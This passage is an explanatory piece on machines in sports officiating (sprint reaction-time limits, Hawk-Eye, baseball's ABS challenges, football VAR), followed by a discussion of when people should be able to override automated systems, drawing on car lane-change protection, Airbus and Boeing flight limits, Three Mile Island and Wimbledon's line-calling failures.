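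That comparison isn't quite fair to the certified system, because the two devices time different events in the body. The gap between their readings matters because it varies. World Athletics could set its limit to allow for a constant gap of 71 ms. In the group between 100 and 119 ms, the certified readings had a standard deviation of 5 ms and the prototype's had one of 19 ms. A constant gap would have given both the same spread, so the gap must have had a standard deviation of at least 14 ms. Ten starts is a very small sample, and some of the variation may be the prototype's own error. Still, the result suggests that two sprinters whose hands respond at the same moment can get readings more than 10 ms apart, so a margin of one millisecond looks very small.

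Milloz and colleagues instead argue that the ten starts in that group were probably false starts that the certified system passed as legal, because 47 ms is well below the physiological limit of 73 to 83 ms. But by the same reasoning, many ordinary starts would also be false starts. In the group above 119 ms, the prototype's average was 76 ms, with a standard deviation of 20. If the readings followed a bell curve, about 22 of those 50 starts would be below 73 ms and about 32 would be below 83. Perhaps the sprinters felt free to guess when the start signal would come, since a false start only meant another attempt. Or perhaps the hands can respond sooner than the proposed limit.

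### A fixed limit or an official's discretion

The athletics writer Cathal Dennehy, quoted by Weir, argued that the cut-off has to be somewhere and that only technology can apply it sensibly. Steve Magness, who writes about sporting performance, replied in effect that there is no scientific basis for treating 0.100 seconds as possible and 0.099 as impossible. Both are right. Any limit will separate two almost identical starts, just as a voting age separates people born a day apart. But someone a day too young to vote is not accused of anything, whereas the false-start rule treats Allen as having started before he heard the gun.

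World Athletics could remove the accusation of guessing by rewriting the rule to ban any detected push within 100 ms of the gun. An athlete with a reading of 0.099 seconds would then break the rule whether or not they had guessed. Very quick starters would know they had to wait slightly, although many people would find it odd for a sprint to penalise a fast reaction.

The case for discretion is that readings contain random error. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 2 ms. A sprinter whose correct reading is 101 ms would be recorded below the 100 ms limit on nearly a third of starts, while one whose correct reading is 105 ms would be recorded below it on fewer than 1 in 100. An official who could disregard a reading just under the limit would spare some of those athletes.

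If the referee excuses 0.099 seconds because it is so close to the limit, it is hard to know where to stop. The next athlete with 0.098 has nearly as good a claim, and another referee might refuse them both. Referees would also face more pressure to excuse some athletes than others. Allen, for example, was an American running in front of an American crowd. Discretion is easier to defend if it rests on evidence beyond the reaction time. For example, the curve from the blocks might show a small twitch that died away before the real push. The Paralympic sprinter Stef Reid has pointed out that pressure on the pad may come only from an athlete readjusting.

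A fixed limit avoids favouritism, but it doesn't correct for faults in the equipment. If a system reads every reaction time 5 ms too low, the error harms only the fastest starters.

### Possible remedies

Measuring the force from sprinters' hands is the most ambitious proposal. Milloz and colleagues' program compares each sprinter's force with his or her own signal in the set position, instead of applying the same force threshold to everyone. But the prototype is over a metre long and nearly 7 centimetres thick, too big for competition. Two people also checked every result by eye, which a starter has no time to do. The program smooths the signal using data from before and after each instant, which can make a sudden rise seem to begin several milliseconds early. A competition version would need faster processing, and World Athletics would have to determine a new limit for it.

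High-speed video could help with twitches and rolling starts because it shows what kind of movement an athlete made. It is weaker evidence of the exact millisecond when the movement began. Ordinary television, at 50 frames a second, leaves 20 ms between pictures, which is too long to distinguish a reaction of 99 ms from one of 101 ms. A camera that takes 1,000 pictures a second, the minimum for photo finishes at the top championships, could in principle distinguish them. But force builds up before the body visibly moves, so someone would still have to decide which picture shows the start of the movement.

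The easiest change would be a tolerance band, with automatic disqualification only for readings below 95 ms. With the same random error of 2 ms, a sprinter who should get 101 would almost never be disqualified, but one who should get 97 would escape disqualification about five times in six. On its own, the band would just lower the limit, and an athlete who recorded 94 ms would be in Allen's position. It would work better if athletes with readings from 95 to 99 ms could run under protest while officials studied the force curve and the video, and the referee could disqualify them afterwards if that evidence showed they had guessed.

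World Athletics could also make more use of the complete record. If the fastest readings in the heats were much lower than at earlier championships, technicians could check the equipment before anyone lost a place in a final.

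## Tennis, baseball and football: automatic calls, challenges and reviews

A tennis match or a baseball game has dozens of close calls, whereas a sprint has only one start to judge. Tennis, baseball and football give machines different roles in deciding these calls. Many major tennis tournaments, including Wimbledon, have no line judges on court. Cameras track every ball, and a recorded voice calls "out". In Major League Baseball (MLB), an umpire judges every pitch, but since 2026 a player who disagrees can appeal to a machine, whose ruling is final. This is a challenge system, in which a human official makes the call and a machine rules only if a player or team appeals. In football, the referee decides, using evidence from machines and video officials.

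| | Tennis | Baseball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the first call | Machine | Umpire | Referee and assistants |
| Who can start a review | No review needed | Batter, pitcher or catcher | Video official |
| Who has the final say | Machine | Machine, after an appeal | Referee |
| What the machine measures | Where the ball lands | Where the pitch crosses the plate | Players' positions and touches of the ball |

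Electronic line calling is at about level 7 on the ten-level scale, and football's video review is at about level 4. Baseball's arrangement doesn't fit the scale, because a player with an interest in the result decides whether to involve the machine.

### What each machine measures

Hawk-Eye, the best-known line-calling system, uses six to ten cameras around the court to reconstruct the ball's path and work out where it landed. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, 2026). That is very accurate for a ball 67 mm across, but some balls land closer than that to the edge of the line. Players hear the same call whether the system measures a ball as 2 mm out or 10 mm out. If the errors follow a bell curve and balls are equally likely to land just inside or just outside, the first ball has about a 1 in 3 chance of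 having touched the line, and the second about 1 in 75.

Automatic calls in baseball depend on the batter's height as well as the ball's path. If the batter doesn't swing, the pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through the strike zone. Otherwise it is called a "ball". Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. The automated zone is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For someone 6 feet tall, that is from about 19 to 39 inches above the ground.

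MLB's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), reports that the system failed to track only four of 88,534 pitches in a 2025 trial, but gives no figure for how accurately it located the rest. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* notes that the challenge system appears to include no margin of error. According to CBS Sports' *How does MLB's ball-strike challenge system work?*, the system overturned calls more than a few times in spring training on pitches it measured as less than 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) in or out of the zone. Most people are about a centimetre taller in the morning than in the evening, so the time of day when a batter was measured could move the top of his zone by 5 mm, more than twice the distance that decided those calls.

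MLB tried several versions of the strike zone. It first tested the three-dimensional zone in the written rules, but curving pitches that barely touched an edge counted as strikes. A flat zone at the front of the plate made strikes of some slow pitches that landed in the dirt, which baseball fans would not accept. MLB then moved the flat zone to the middle of the plate, which produced calls closer to those people were used to. Umpire Scorecards now uses this zone as the definition of a strike, because the machine can overrule umpires based on it. That settles which pitches umpires should call strikes, although the machine can still measure the ball's path incorrectly.

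In football, an attacker who takes part in play is offside if he was beyond the second-last defender, usually the last one in front of the goalkeeper, when a team-mate touched the ball. There are exceptions, for example if he was behind the ball. Semi-automated offside technology uses cameras to track points on the players' bodies, and a sensor in the ball to find the moment of the touch. The sensor takes a reading every 2 milliseconds. If an attacker runs forward at 7 metres per second while a defender steps the other way at 3, their relative position changes by 1 centimetre every millisecond. An official using television pictures 20 milliseconds apart could be wrong by up to 20 centimetres, while the sensor reduces that part of the error to about 2. The cameras also add some error in locating a shoulder or a boot.

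Robson (2026) reports in *What to know about new rules and technology* that FIFA, football's world governing body, said the sensors could determine "any slight contact". Very sensitive sensors can still raise false alarms, and FIFA's statement doesn't include a false-alarm rate for these.

### How review changed the line judges

Tennis also had a challenge system before machines replaced line judges. From 2006, players at many tournaments could appeal to Hawk-Eye, which publicly upheld or reversed the call. Almog and colleagues studied how this affected officials' initial calls. They compared 109 men's singles matches without review to 589 with it, leaving out clay courts. Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could appeal, so the researchers could check calls from both periods against the same measurement. They used records of the challenges,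 and videos of some matches, to work out what officials had called before any correction.

When balls landed within 20 mm of the line, the adjusted rate of "in" calls rose from 42.8% without review to 49.0% with it. Without review, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed just out, and the adjusted rate of this error was 8.6 percentage points higher with review. For balls that landed just in, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review.

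The likely reason is that the two errors have different consequences when Hawk-Eye reveals them. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, the correction establishes who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire has to judge whether it affected play and either award the point or order a replay, a decision the players can also dispute. An official who isn't sure therefore has a reason to call the ball in.

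Officials' behavior during matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, they became less likely to repeat that kind of error, and the change was larger when they had wrongly called a ball out. But they may also have learned from the corrections or wanted to avoid embarrassment, and the study can't separate these explanations. A leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

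The tournaments with review were not chosen at random, so other differences between tournaments might explain part of the result. Almog and colleagues found a smaller shift in the same direction when they included only events they observed both with and without review, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The unadjusted figures for all balls within 100 mm of the line show how much of the improvement came from the officials and how much from the corrections.

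| Errors per 100 close calls | Without review | With review, before corrections | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out balls called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| In balls called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Officials don't seem to have become careless because a machine might correct them. Their original calls, before any correction, contained slightly fewer errors overall, though after adjustment the drop was small enough to be due to chance. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, their error rate rose by about 7 percentage points.

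The officials' new habit isn't necessarily an improvement, because the two errors may not do equal harm. Almog and colleagues calculate that the habit makes review less valuable if leaving an out ball called in does more than about four times as much harm as leaving an in ball called out. When an organisation adds automatic review to some other job, its staff may also shift towards the error that is less awkward to correct, even if that error is worse for everyone else.

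The players' appeals corrected only 3.4 of the 12.5 errors. Players very rarely ran out of challenges, so they probably didn't notice most of the other errors or weren't confident enough to appeal. This is a good reason to let the machine call every ball, since corrections then don't depend on what a player saw from the other end of the court. The machine still makes errors, but they should mostly affect balls within a few millimetres of the edge. It also has to be running, and at Wimbledon in 2025 someone switched it off by mistake on part of one court.

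### What baseball's overturn rate means

Each baseball team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when the machine confirms the umpire's call. A player has about two seconds to challenge a call by tapping his cap or helmet, and may not get help from the bench. In the 2025 trial, a challenge took about 14 seconds on average.

During the first full season, players made 10,557 challenges and the machine overturned 5,686 of the calls, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49%, and pitchers, who rarely challenged, 40%. The overall rate was almost the same in mid-June, when Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* counted 4,452 challenges, 53.3% of them successful.

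About half of challenged calls are overturned, but the error rate for all calls is lower because players challenge the ones that look wrong. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged about 2.6% of all ball and strike calls. At that rate, 1,000 calls lead to 26 challenges and 14 reversals, so 1.4% of all calls are overturned. The true error rate must be higher, because some of the 974 unchallenged calls were wrong too.

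*Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a third strike called on Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte didn't challenge the call, and the inning ended. Players have to weigh the chance of winning a challenge against the value of keeping it for later, so the overturn rate depends on the situation as well as on the umpire.

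| Challenges up to mid-June 2026 | Number | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First inning, two challenges left | 407 | 60.2% |
| Ninth inning, two challenges left | 300 | 36.3% |
| First pitch to a batter | 967 | 58.9% |
| Pitch with three balls and two strikes | 410 | 38.3% |

A team that still has two challenges in the ninth inning has little reason to save them, so its players appeal on weaker evidence. Umpires probably haven't become much more accurate by then. Players also appeal on weaker evidence when the count is three balls and two strikes, because the call will end the batter's turn.

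For the same reason, the overturn rate is a poor way to rank umpires. Suppose one umpire makes two obvious mistakes in a game, and players challenge only those two calls. His overturn rate is 100%. Another umpire makes 12 less obvious mistakes, and players challenge ten of his calls, five of which are wrong. His overturn rate is only 50%, but he made six times as many mistakes. Among umpires with more than 100 challenges, the actual rates ranged from 42% to 66%, but these rates alone are little help in judging who was best.

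A fairer measure uses every called pitch. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. They estimated the point at each edge of the zone where umpires switch from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply they switch, which indicates their consistency. In 2026 this boundary moved closer to the automated zone than the earlier trend would predict, while consistency mostly followed its existing trend. Umpires therefore seem to have learned where the edges of the automated zone are without becoming much better at judging the ball's location.

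After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their later calls near that edge, but the effect didn't consistently last into the next game. Players also let stand many calls that the machine would have overturned. Lee and colleagues tried to account for the new definition of the strike zone, but it took effect in the same season as the challenges, and for every umpire. The study therefore can't prove that the prospect of an appeal caused the change.

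### Video evidence and the referee

Football's video assistant referee (VAR) watches replays in a separate room. If the officials seem to have made a "clear and obvious" error or missed something serious, the VAR can recommend a review. The referee then usually watches the incident on a monitor beside the pitch and makes the final decision.

Western News cites a 2021 study of 2,195 matches in 13 countries, in which referees were right 92.1% of the time initially and 98.3% after VAR intervened. But it doesn't say who judged which decisions were correct. This matters more in football than in tennis, because no instrument can check whether a push was a foul. For fouls, the study's figures can measure only how often referees agreed with the assessors. If the assessors had similar training to the VAR and watched the same replays, they would tend to agree with the VAR, even where many players or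 spectators would not.

Baseball also uses human video review for other decisions, such as whether a runner was out. In 2026 teams requested 1,294 of these reviews. Officials overturned 52.9% of the calls, confirmed 18.8%, and let 28.4% stand because the video wasn't clear enough to overturn them. The average review took 1 minute 25 seconds, about six times as long as a review by the automatic system.

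The human reviewers are slower, but they have a way of dealing with doubt. Apart from technical failures, the automatic system calls every pitch either a ball or a strike, even one that barely misses the zone. MLB could let the umpire's call stand whenever the pitch's measured distance from the edge of the zone was smaller than the system's likely error. Pitches near the limit of that margin would still cause disputes, and fans would sometimes see a graphic of a pitch outside the zone that remained a strike. Umpires might prefer this rule, though. The catcher J.T. Realmuto, quoted by KSL, said that "they do not like it" when the machine overturns them by less than a tenth of an inch.

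Replays can also make some judgements worse. A study of 88 elite referees from five countries, which Western News also cites, found that they gave harsher penalties when they watched incidents in slow motion. Slow motion shows more clearly where one player's boot touched another's leg, but it can make a clumsy tackle look deliberate. Football's protocol therefore allows slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and generally requires normal speed for judging the force of a foul. Big Technology's *Automation Makes The World Cup Worse* gives the example of the American striker Folarin Balogun, who was sent off after a slowed-down review at the 2026 World Cup.

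### Two disallowed goals

Two goals at the same World Cup show how disputes about measurement differ from disputes about judgement. In the round of 32, Croatia's Josko Gvardiol seemed to have equalised at 2–2 against Portugal in added time, but the sensor in the ball had registered a very slight touch by another Croatian player earlier in the move. The touch wasn't visible on replays, and Big Technology reports that the ball apparently grazed the tip of the player's hair. Officials have to check for offside at each touch by a team-mate, so a player can be onside when the ball is passed and offside a fraction of a second later, when it brushes a team-mate's head. The referee disallowed the goal, and Croatia went out.

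The written rule supports the decision, because it refers to a touch and doesn't require anyone to notice it. The main objection is that the offside rule is meant to stop attackers from waiting near the opponents' goal for a pass, and a touch that nobody felt doesn't help them do that. One reader of Big Technology's article argued that enforcing offside to the millimetre changes the rule, because the people who wrote it expected humans to judge it at match speed.

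At present, any touch the sensor can detect counts. Lawmakers could instead count only touches that visibly change the ball's path. Officials would then have to decide how much of a change is enough, or the lawmakers could set a number that fits the rule's purpose and let the machine apply it.

In the next round, Egypt led Argentina 1–0 when Mostafa Ziko scored again. The VAR recommended a review because earlier in the move an Egyptian player had stepped on an opponent's foot, more than 80 metres from the goal. Western News gives the time between the contact and Ziko's goal both as 17 seconds and as nearly a minute. The referee disallowed the goal, and Argentina went on to win 3–2.

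A sensor could measure the time, the distance and the force on the defender's foot, but none of these would show whether the foul belonged to the same attack as the goal. FIFA sets no time or distance limit. The former referee Chris Foy thought it was one continuous move because the ball kept travelling forward, but Mark Clattenburg, also a former referee, thought too much time and distance separated the foul from the goal. Under a fixed limit of 15 seconds, the goal would have stood whichever account of the interval is correct, but decisions in close cases would be as arbitrary as under the false-start limit. A person can instead consider whether the defenders had time to recover.

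Norway had a goal against England disallowed in the quarter-finals because Erling Haaland pushed an opponent over just before a team-mate took the corner that led to it. A clarification for the tournament allowed officials to review a foul before a restart if it directly affected a goal. However, the review apparently didn't consider the earlier jostling between the two players. Video officials influence what the referee sees as the offence by choosing where the clip starts.

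The rules on when the VAR may intervene can also cause two players who dive in the same way to be treated very differently. In another quarter-final, the referee showed an Argentine player a yellow card for fouling Switzerland's Breel Embolo, but the video showed that Embolo had pretended to be fouled. The VAR could recommend a review because the referee had given a card to the wrong player. Embolo then got his second yellow card and was sent off. If the referee had awarded only a free kick, that rule wouldn't have allowed the VAR to intervene.

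A Western News article by two researchers on the ethics of AI in football suggests that the referee's original decision should determine what a review examines. It also proposes that FIFA publish a note after the match explaining when the incident happened, how far from the goal it was, and why it still mattered. Such a note wouldn't have satisfied Egypt, but it would make similar cases easier to compare than when officials keep their reasons private.

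### Fairness, flow and the referee's standing

Supporters of automatic calls cite equal treatment as well as accuracy. Earlier research found that baseball umpires tended to favour high-status pitchers, and in Lee and colleagues' study the differences associated with players' status narrowed in 2026. A player's fame should not affect the call, so this is a gain even if the total number of errors hardly changes. Pierluigi Collina, who is in charge of FIFA's referees, says football needs the technology because "unfortunately, humans don't trust humans", a remark that gives Day (2026) its title.

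Critics think the machines spoil the game for spectators. Croatia's coach, Zlatko Dalić, said that "all these decisions take the joy out of football". Collina says the emotion is doubled, presumably because fans can celebrate again when a review confirms a goal. Neither side has much evidence. Coaches mostly complain about decisions that went against them. Another reader told Big Technology that the tournament was much better this way and that the article had offered no data to the contrary.

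Baseball has collected more data, though mostly from its own surveys, and MLB had an interest in a good result. During the 2025 trial, 72% of the fans surveyed said that challenges had improved their experience. MLB's guide also reports that 69% wanted to move to full automation and 31% wanted to continue with human umpires. Those figures add up to 100%, so fans who preferred challenges apparently had no answer of their own. A 2023 survey of players and coaches in Triple-A, the level below the major leagues, did offer all three options:

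| Preferred system | Share of Triple-A players and coaches |
|---|---|
| Umpire with challenges | 60% |
| Umpire alone | 24% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 16% |

If a machine called every pitch, catchers would have no use for "framing", the skill of catching a pitch so that it looks more like a strike. This gave players a reason to resist full automation that had little to do with accuracy. Protecting a way of misleading officials would be strange in most workplaces, but a sport can decide that it is part of the game. Full automation also led to more walks in the minor leagues, which made games longer.

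Challenging calls has become a new skill. In the first weeks of the season, the catcher Hunter Feduccia called it "its own game inside the game" (Associated Press, *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best*, 2026). The New York Yankees' manager, Aaron Boone, said he liked the system a little more than before but might still be somewhat against it.

Baseball's reviews may annoy people less than football's because the players ask for them and get an answer in about 15 seconds. A team that has no challenges left when it needs one can partly blame itself. Reversing a ball or strike call usually changes only the count, while a football review can take away the only goal of the match after fans have celebrated it. If these explanations are right, more accurate cameras alone wouldn't make football's reviews as popular as baseball's.

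Adam Silver, the commissioner of the National Basketball Association (NBA), said in May 2026 that the league would automate decisions such as which team last touched a ball that went out of bounds. Referees would still decide fouls. In CNA's *NBA-League to use AI for objective calls, Silver says*, he explains that there is often contact on every play, but not always a foul. The league argues that referees who don't have to watch the lines can concentrate on these harder judgements and get more of them right (Tribune Chronicle, 2025). This prediction is plausible, but the tennis study shows that officials can respond to a machine in ways its buyers didn't plan.

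The NBA's present system relies more on people. When a player may have illegally touched a shot on its way to the basket, an official finds the video frame of the touch. A program then uses tracking data to work out whether the ball was rising or falling at that moment. According to Scientific American, a person still makes the final decision. In the tool's first season, the league used it for just over 80 reviews.

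The referees who spoke to Defector in 2026 all supported using better technology to fix errors, especially ones that could decide a game, but they were less enthusiastic about calls that start with the machine. Zach Zarba, who has refereed in the NBA for 24 seasons, worried about interruptions to play. Referees who tried devices for receiving alerts from the video officials generally liked the ones worn on the wrist, but headsets distracted them and made it harder to hear players and coaches.

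Part of a referee's standing comes from those conversations. Players from all 30 NBA teams rated the league's 73 referees in a 2025–26 survey by their union, the NBPA. Grant Williams, a union officer, said players thought the best officials were the great communicators, according to the NBPA. A referee may therefore lose little standing by giving up calls that need no explanation. He would lose more by having to announce a machine's foul call without being able to tell the player what he did wrong.

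Whether automatic calls interrupt the game depends largely on their speed. Video officials currently take about 40 seconds on average to reach a definite decision on an out-of-bounds play. NBA teams have 24 seconds to take a shot, so by then both teams might have attacked, and a correction would have to cancel any points they had scored. The league eventually aims to alert referees within about half a second, which would let them stop play before either team had done much with the ball.

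## Who may override the machine or switch it off

If an alert reaches an NBA referee within half a second, the referee still decides whether to blow the whistle. If the machine stopped play by itself, the league would have to decide whether the referee could cancel the stoppage. People who agree that a machine should act without waiting for approval often disagree about whether a person should be able to override it, especially when it blocks something a person is deliberately trying to do.

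### A car that blocks a lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan followed their model of automatic braking with one about changing lanes. In the second model, a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster car approaching from behind in the next lane. The computer infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

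If a driver starts to change lanes when the next lane isn't clear, the computer could sound a warning. It could also apply soft protection, which makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer but lets the driver change lanes by turning it harder. Under hard protection, the computer ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver can't override it.

Let A stand for a driver who is starting to change lanes, and U and S for an unsafe and a safe gap. Quotation marks again show the computer's reading. If the gap is unsafe, the chances of preventing a collision are:

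P(warning works) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

P(soft protection works) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | stiff wheel)

P(hard protection works) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection does at least as well as the other two because it doesn't depend on the driver giving up. If the gap is safe, all three designs intervene wrongly with the same probability, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S), but the consequences differ.

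Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer recognises 95% of lane changes and 95% of unsafe gaps, and mistakes 1 safe gap in 100 for an unsafe one. Six in ten drivers abandon the lane change after a warning, and eight in ten do so when the wheel stiffens. One lane change in 1,000 is unsafe and would end in a collision if completed.

| In 100,000 lane changes | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
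|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 100 | 54 | 72 | 90 |
| Safe lane changes wrongly opposed | 949 | 949 | 949 |
| Safe lane changes the driver can't make | 0 | 0 | 949 |

Hard protection prevents 18 more collisions than soft protection but blocks 949 safe lane changes, about 53 for each extra collision prevented. Most of the blocked drivers lose only a few seconds, but some may be trying to steer around a ladder that has fallen off a lorry. If more than about 1 in 53 blocked drivers has an equally bad crash because they couldn't change lanes, soft protection is better, provided that drivers in that position do push harder to override it.

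The model omits this danger because "unsafe" describes only the lane the driver is entering. If a driver swerves in front of a faster car to avoid a child, the model treats the swerve as an unsafe lane change and counts blocking it as a success.

Wrong interventions are also hard to reduce. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to misses, and that no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. The computer has to guess the driver's intention early, which is harder than detecting a foot on the brake pedal.

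The researchers conclude that hard protection is always the most effective at preventing the collision, but don't recommend it without qualification. Drivers in the simulator tests minded a blocked lane change more than automatic braking. The researchers suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. They propose letting the machine take authority and the driver take it back, as soft protection does.

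Japan's guidelines for driver assistance required that drivers be able to override a system while it is operating. But *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) observes that emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, and in that time a driver would have to notice that something was wrong, decide to intervene and act.

### Airbus and Boeing

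Airliners have had both hard and soft limits for decades. On Airbus models since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers normally prevent pilots from leaving the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. For example, pilots can't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, two and a half times the normal force of gravity. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which followed in 1995. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and keep turning.

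Hard limits make an emergency simpler. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft just short of a stall. Without that protection, a pilot has to find the limit by feel while avoiding the mountain.

Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at a peak of about 5 g, twice what Airbus's computers would allow. The aircraft was badly bent, but everyone survived. However, the dive began when the aircraft rolled over after an engine lost power, so limits on its bank angle might have prevented it.

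Even on an Airbus, pilots can remove most of the computers' limits by switching off some of the units that process air data. The computers also drop these limits themselves when the sensors disagree too much. A Lufthansa A321 crew had to intervene this way in November 2014. Two of the aircraft's three angle sensors had frozen at the same reading during the climb from Bilbao, so the computers rejected the third, which was correct. They pushed the nose down as if the aircraft was about to stall, and it lost about 4,000 feet. The captain had to keep the stick pulled back to hold the aircraft level until the crew switched off an air-data unit, which stopped the computers from pushing the nose down.

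Both manufacturers let pilots overrule the computers, but Boeing makes it easier. A Boeing pilot can do it with one hard pull on the controls, while an Airbus pilot has to diagnose the fault and find the right switch. The extra steps prevent hasty mistakes but take time that a crew near the ground may not have.

### What the operators saw at Three Mile Island

An operator with a switch and plenty of time can still make a disastrous decision. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

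About two minutes later, the falling pressure triggered the emergency pumps, which began forcing in around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Less than three minutes after that, the operators turned off one pump and cut the flow from the other to below 100 gallons a minute.

They did this because their instruments seemed to show too much water. No gauge measured the level in the reactor itself, so operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam at the top. That level was now rising fast, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because without the cushion a sudden change in pressure could damage the pipes.

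Normally, a high level in the pressuriser means that the reactor has plenty of water. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser, so water and steam rose through the tank towards the leak while the reactor was losing water. A control panel light also suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which made it harder to notice signs of the leak, such as the low pressure.

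The leak continued for more than two hours, until a newly arrived supervisor suspected the cause and had a second valve closed to stop it. By the time the operators had restored steady cooling, about half the core had melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators had authority and, after the first few minutes, plenty of time. An "Are you sure?" message would probably have made no difference, because they were sure. They were applying what they had learned to a misleading gauge, and operators at a similar plant in Ohio had cut back the cooling for much the same reason in 1977. But a person also stopped the leak, so the accident doesn't justify locking operators out completely.

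### Three points on Centre Court

At Wimbledon in 2025, the operators of the line-calling system switched it off by mistake on part of one side of Centre Court, according to Associated Press' *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed* (2025). Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving from that side at 4–4 in the first set, one point from winning the game, when the system failed to call out a backhand by Sonay Kartal that landed well beyond the baseline.

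Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. An automated voice said "stop, stop", and the umpire, Nico Helwerth, telephoned the organisers (Sridhar, 2025, *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests*). He then ordered a replay because the system hadn't tracked the ball. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and the game but won the match. She said Helwerth told her afterwards that he thought the ball was out.

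At Wimbledon, the electronic tracking had been off for three points before anyone noticed. Fendrich (2025) reports in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* that two officials should have told the umpire it was off, and that Sally Bolton, the All England Club's chief executive, also blamed him. Yet Sridhar quotes her as saying on the same day that he "acted entirely correctly". The umpire may have followed the protocol but missed a chance to make the call himself.

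The club then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually, and said in a statement that "this error cannot now be repeated" (eNCA, *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder*). This is a real improvement, because nobody at Wimbledon needs to turn off a working tracker during a game, and doing so by mistake can change the result.

But the operators also lost a quick way to stop a tracker that is giving wrong calls. According to the tennis site Open Court, the system wrongly called a ball out during a doubles match at Delray Beach in 2021. The umpire overruled the call and radioed the operators to check that they had set the system for doubles, which uses a wider court. An umpire can correct a single wrong call by overruling it, but a camera that someone has knocked out of position could produce one every few minutes. It would then be better to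 switch the system off and have people make the calls until technicians had fixed it.

The change also did not address other malfunctions. Two days later, in the quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system called "fault" on a shot during a rally, although the tracking was on this time. *The All England Club says video review is coming to six courts* attributes the resulting replay to a system failure.

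### Wimbledon in 2026

For 2026, Wimbledon introduced video review on six show courts, where players could request it as often as they liked for certain decisions by the umpire, such as whether the ball had bounced twice. Players still could not challenge the electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). The All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026) also announced that scoreboards on every court would display "out" and "fault" calls.

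The scoreboards help players who can't hear the voice, but they wouldn't have helped Helwerth much, because a blank display can mean either that the ball was in or that the tracking is switched off.

In June, a power cut disabled the whole line-calling system at the Wimbledon qualifying tournament in Roehampton, and play stopped on every court for more than an hour (dpa, *Wimbledon qualifying disrupted by power outage*, 2026). Sixteen matches were in progress, and organisers postponed the restart several times (Bluewin, *Les matches des qualifs interrompus par une panne insolite*). Lulu Sun's match stopped on set point (Tennis.kiwi, *Lulu Sun falls just short after bizarre stoppage at Wimbledon qualifying*, 2026). The system had already disrupted play that Monday (Reuters, *Line calling system glitch halts play at Wimbledon qualifying*).

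Stopping play was safe, because nobody lost a point to a wrong call. But the delay was a burden on a day when the temperature passed 30°C, and it was necessary only because the tournament had not arranged for people to call the lines.

### Slips and bad decisions

Psychologists distinguish a slip, in which someone does something they didn't intend, from a mistake, in which they correctly carry out a bad plan. Wimbledon's operators made a slip, while those at Three Mile Island made a mistake. An override that prevents one kind of error may not prevent the other.

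Requiring two deliberate steps to switch off the machine, such as lifting a cover and then turning a key, mainly prevents slips. If an operator presses the wrong control in one match in 1,000 and confirms it without thinking one time in five, accidental switch-offs fall to one in 5,000 matches. The second step also causes delay when the machine really is wrong, and it does little to stop an operator who is confidently mistaken.

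Operators may also come to perform the second step out of habit. Bolton said that people switched the tracking off between matches, so an operator who confirmed this several times a day could easily do so without thinking during a game. It might be better to require the umpire's agreement before anyone turns off the tracking mid-match. The umpire would refuse an accidental request, and would know that the machine was off after agreeing to a genuine one.

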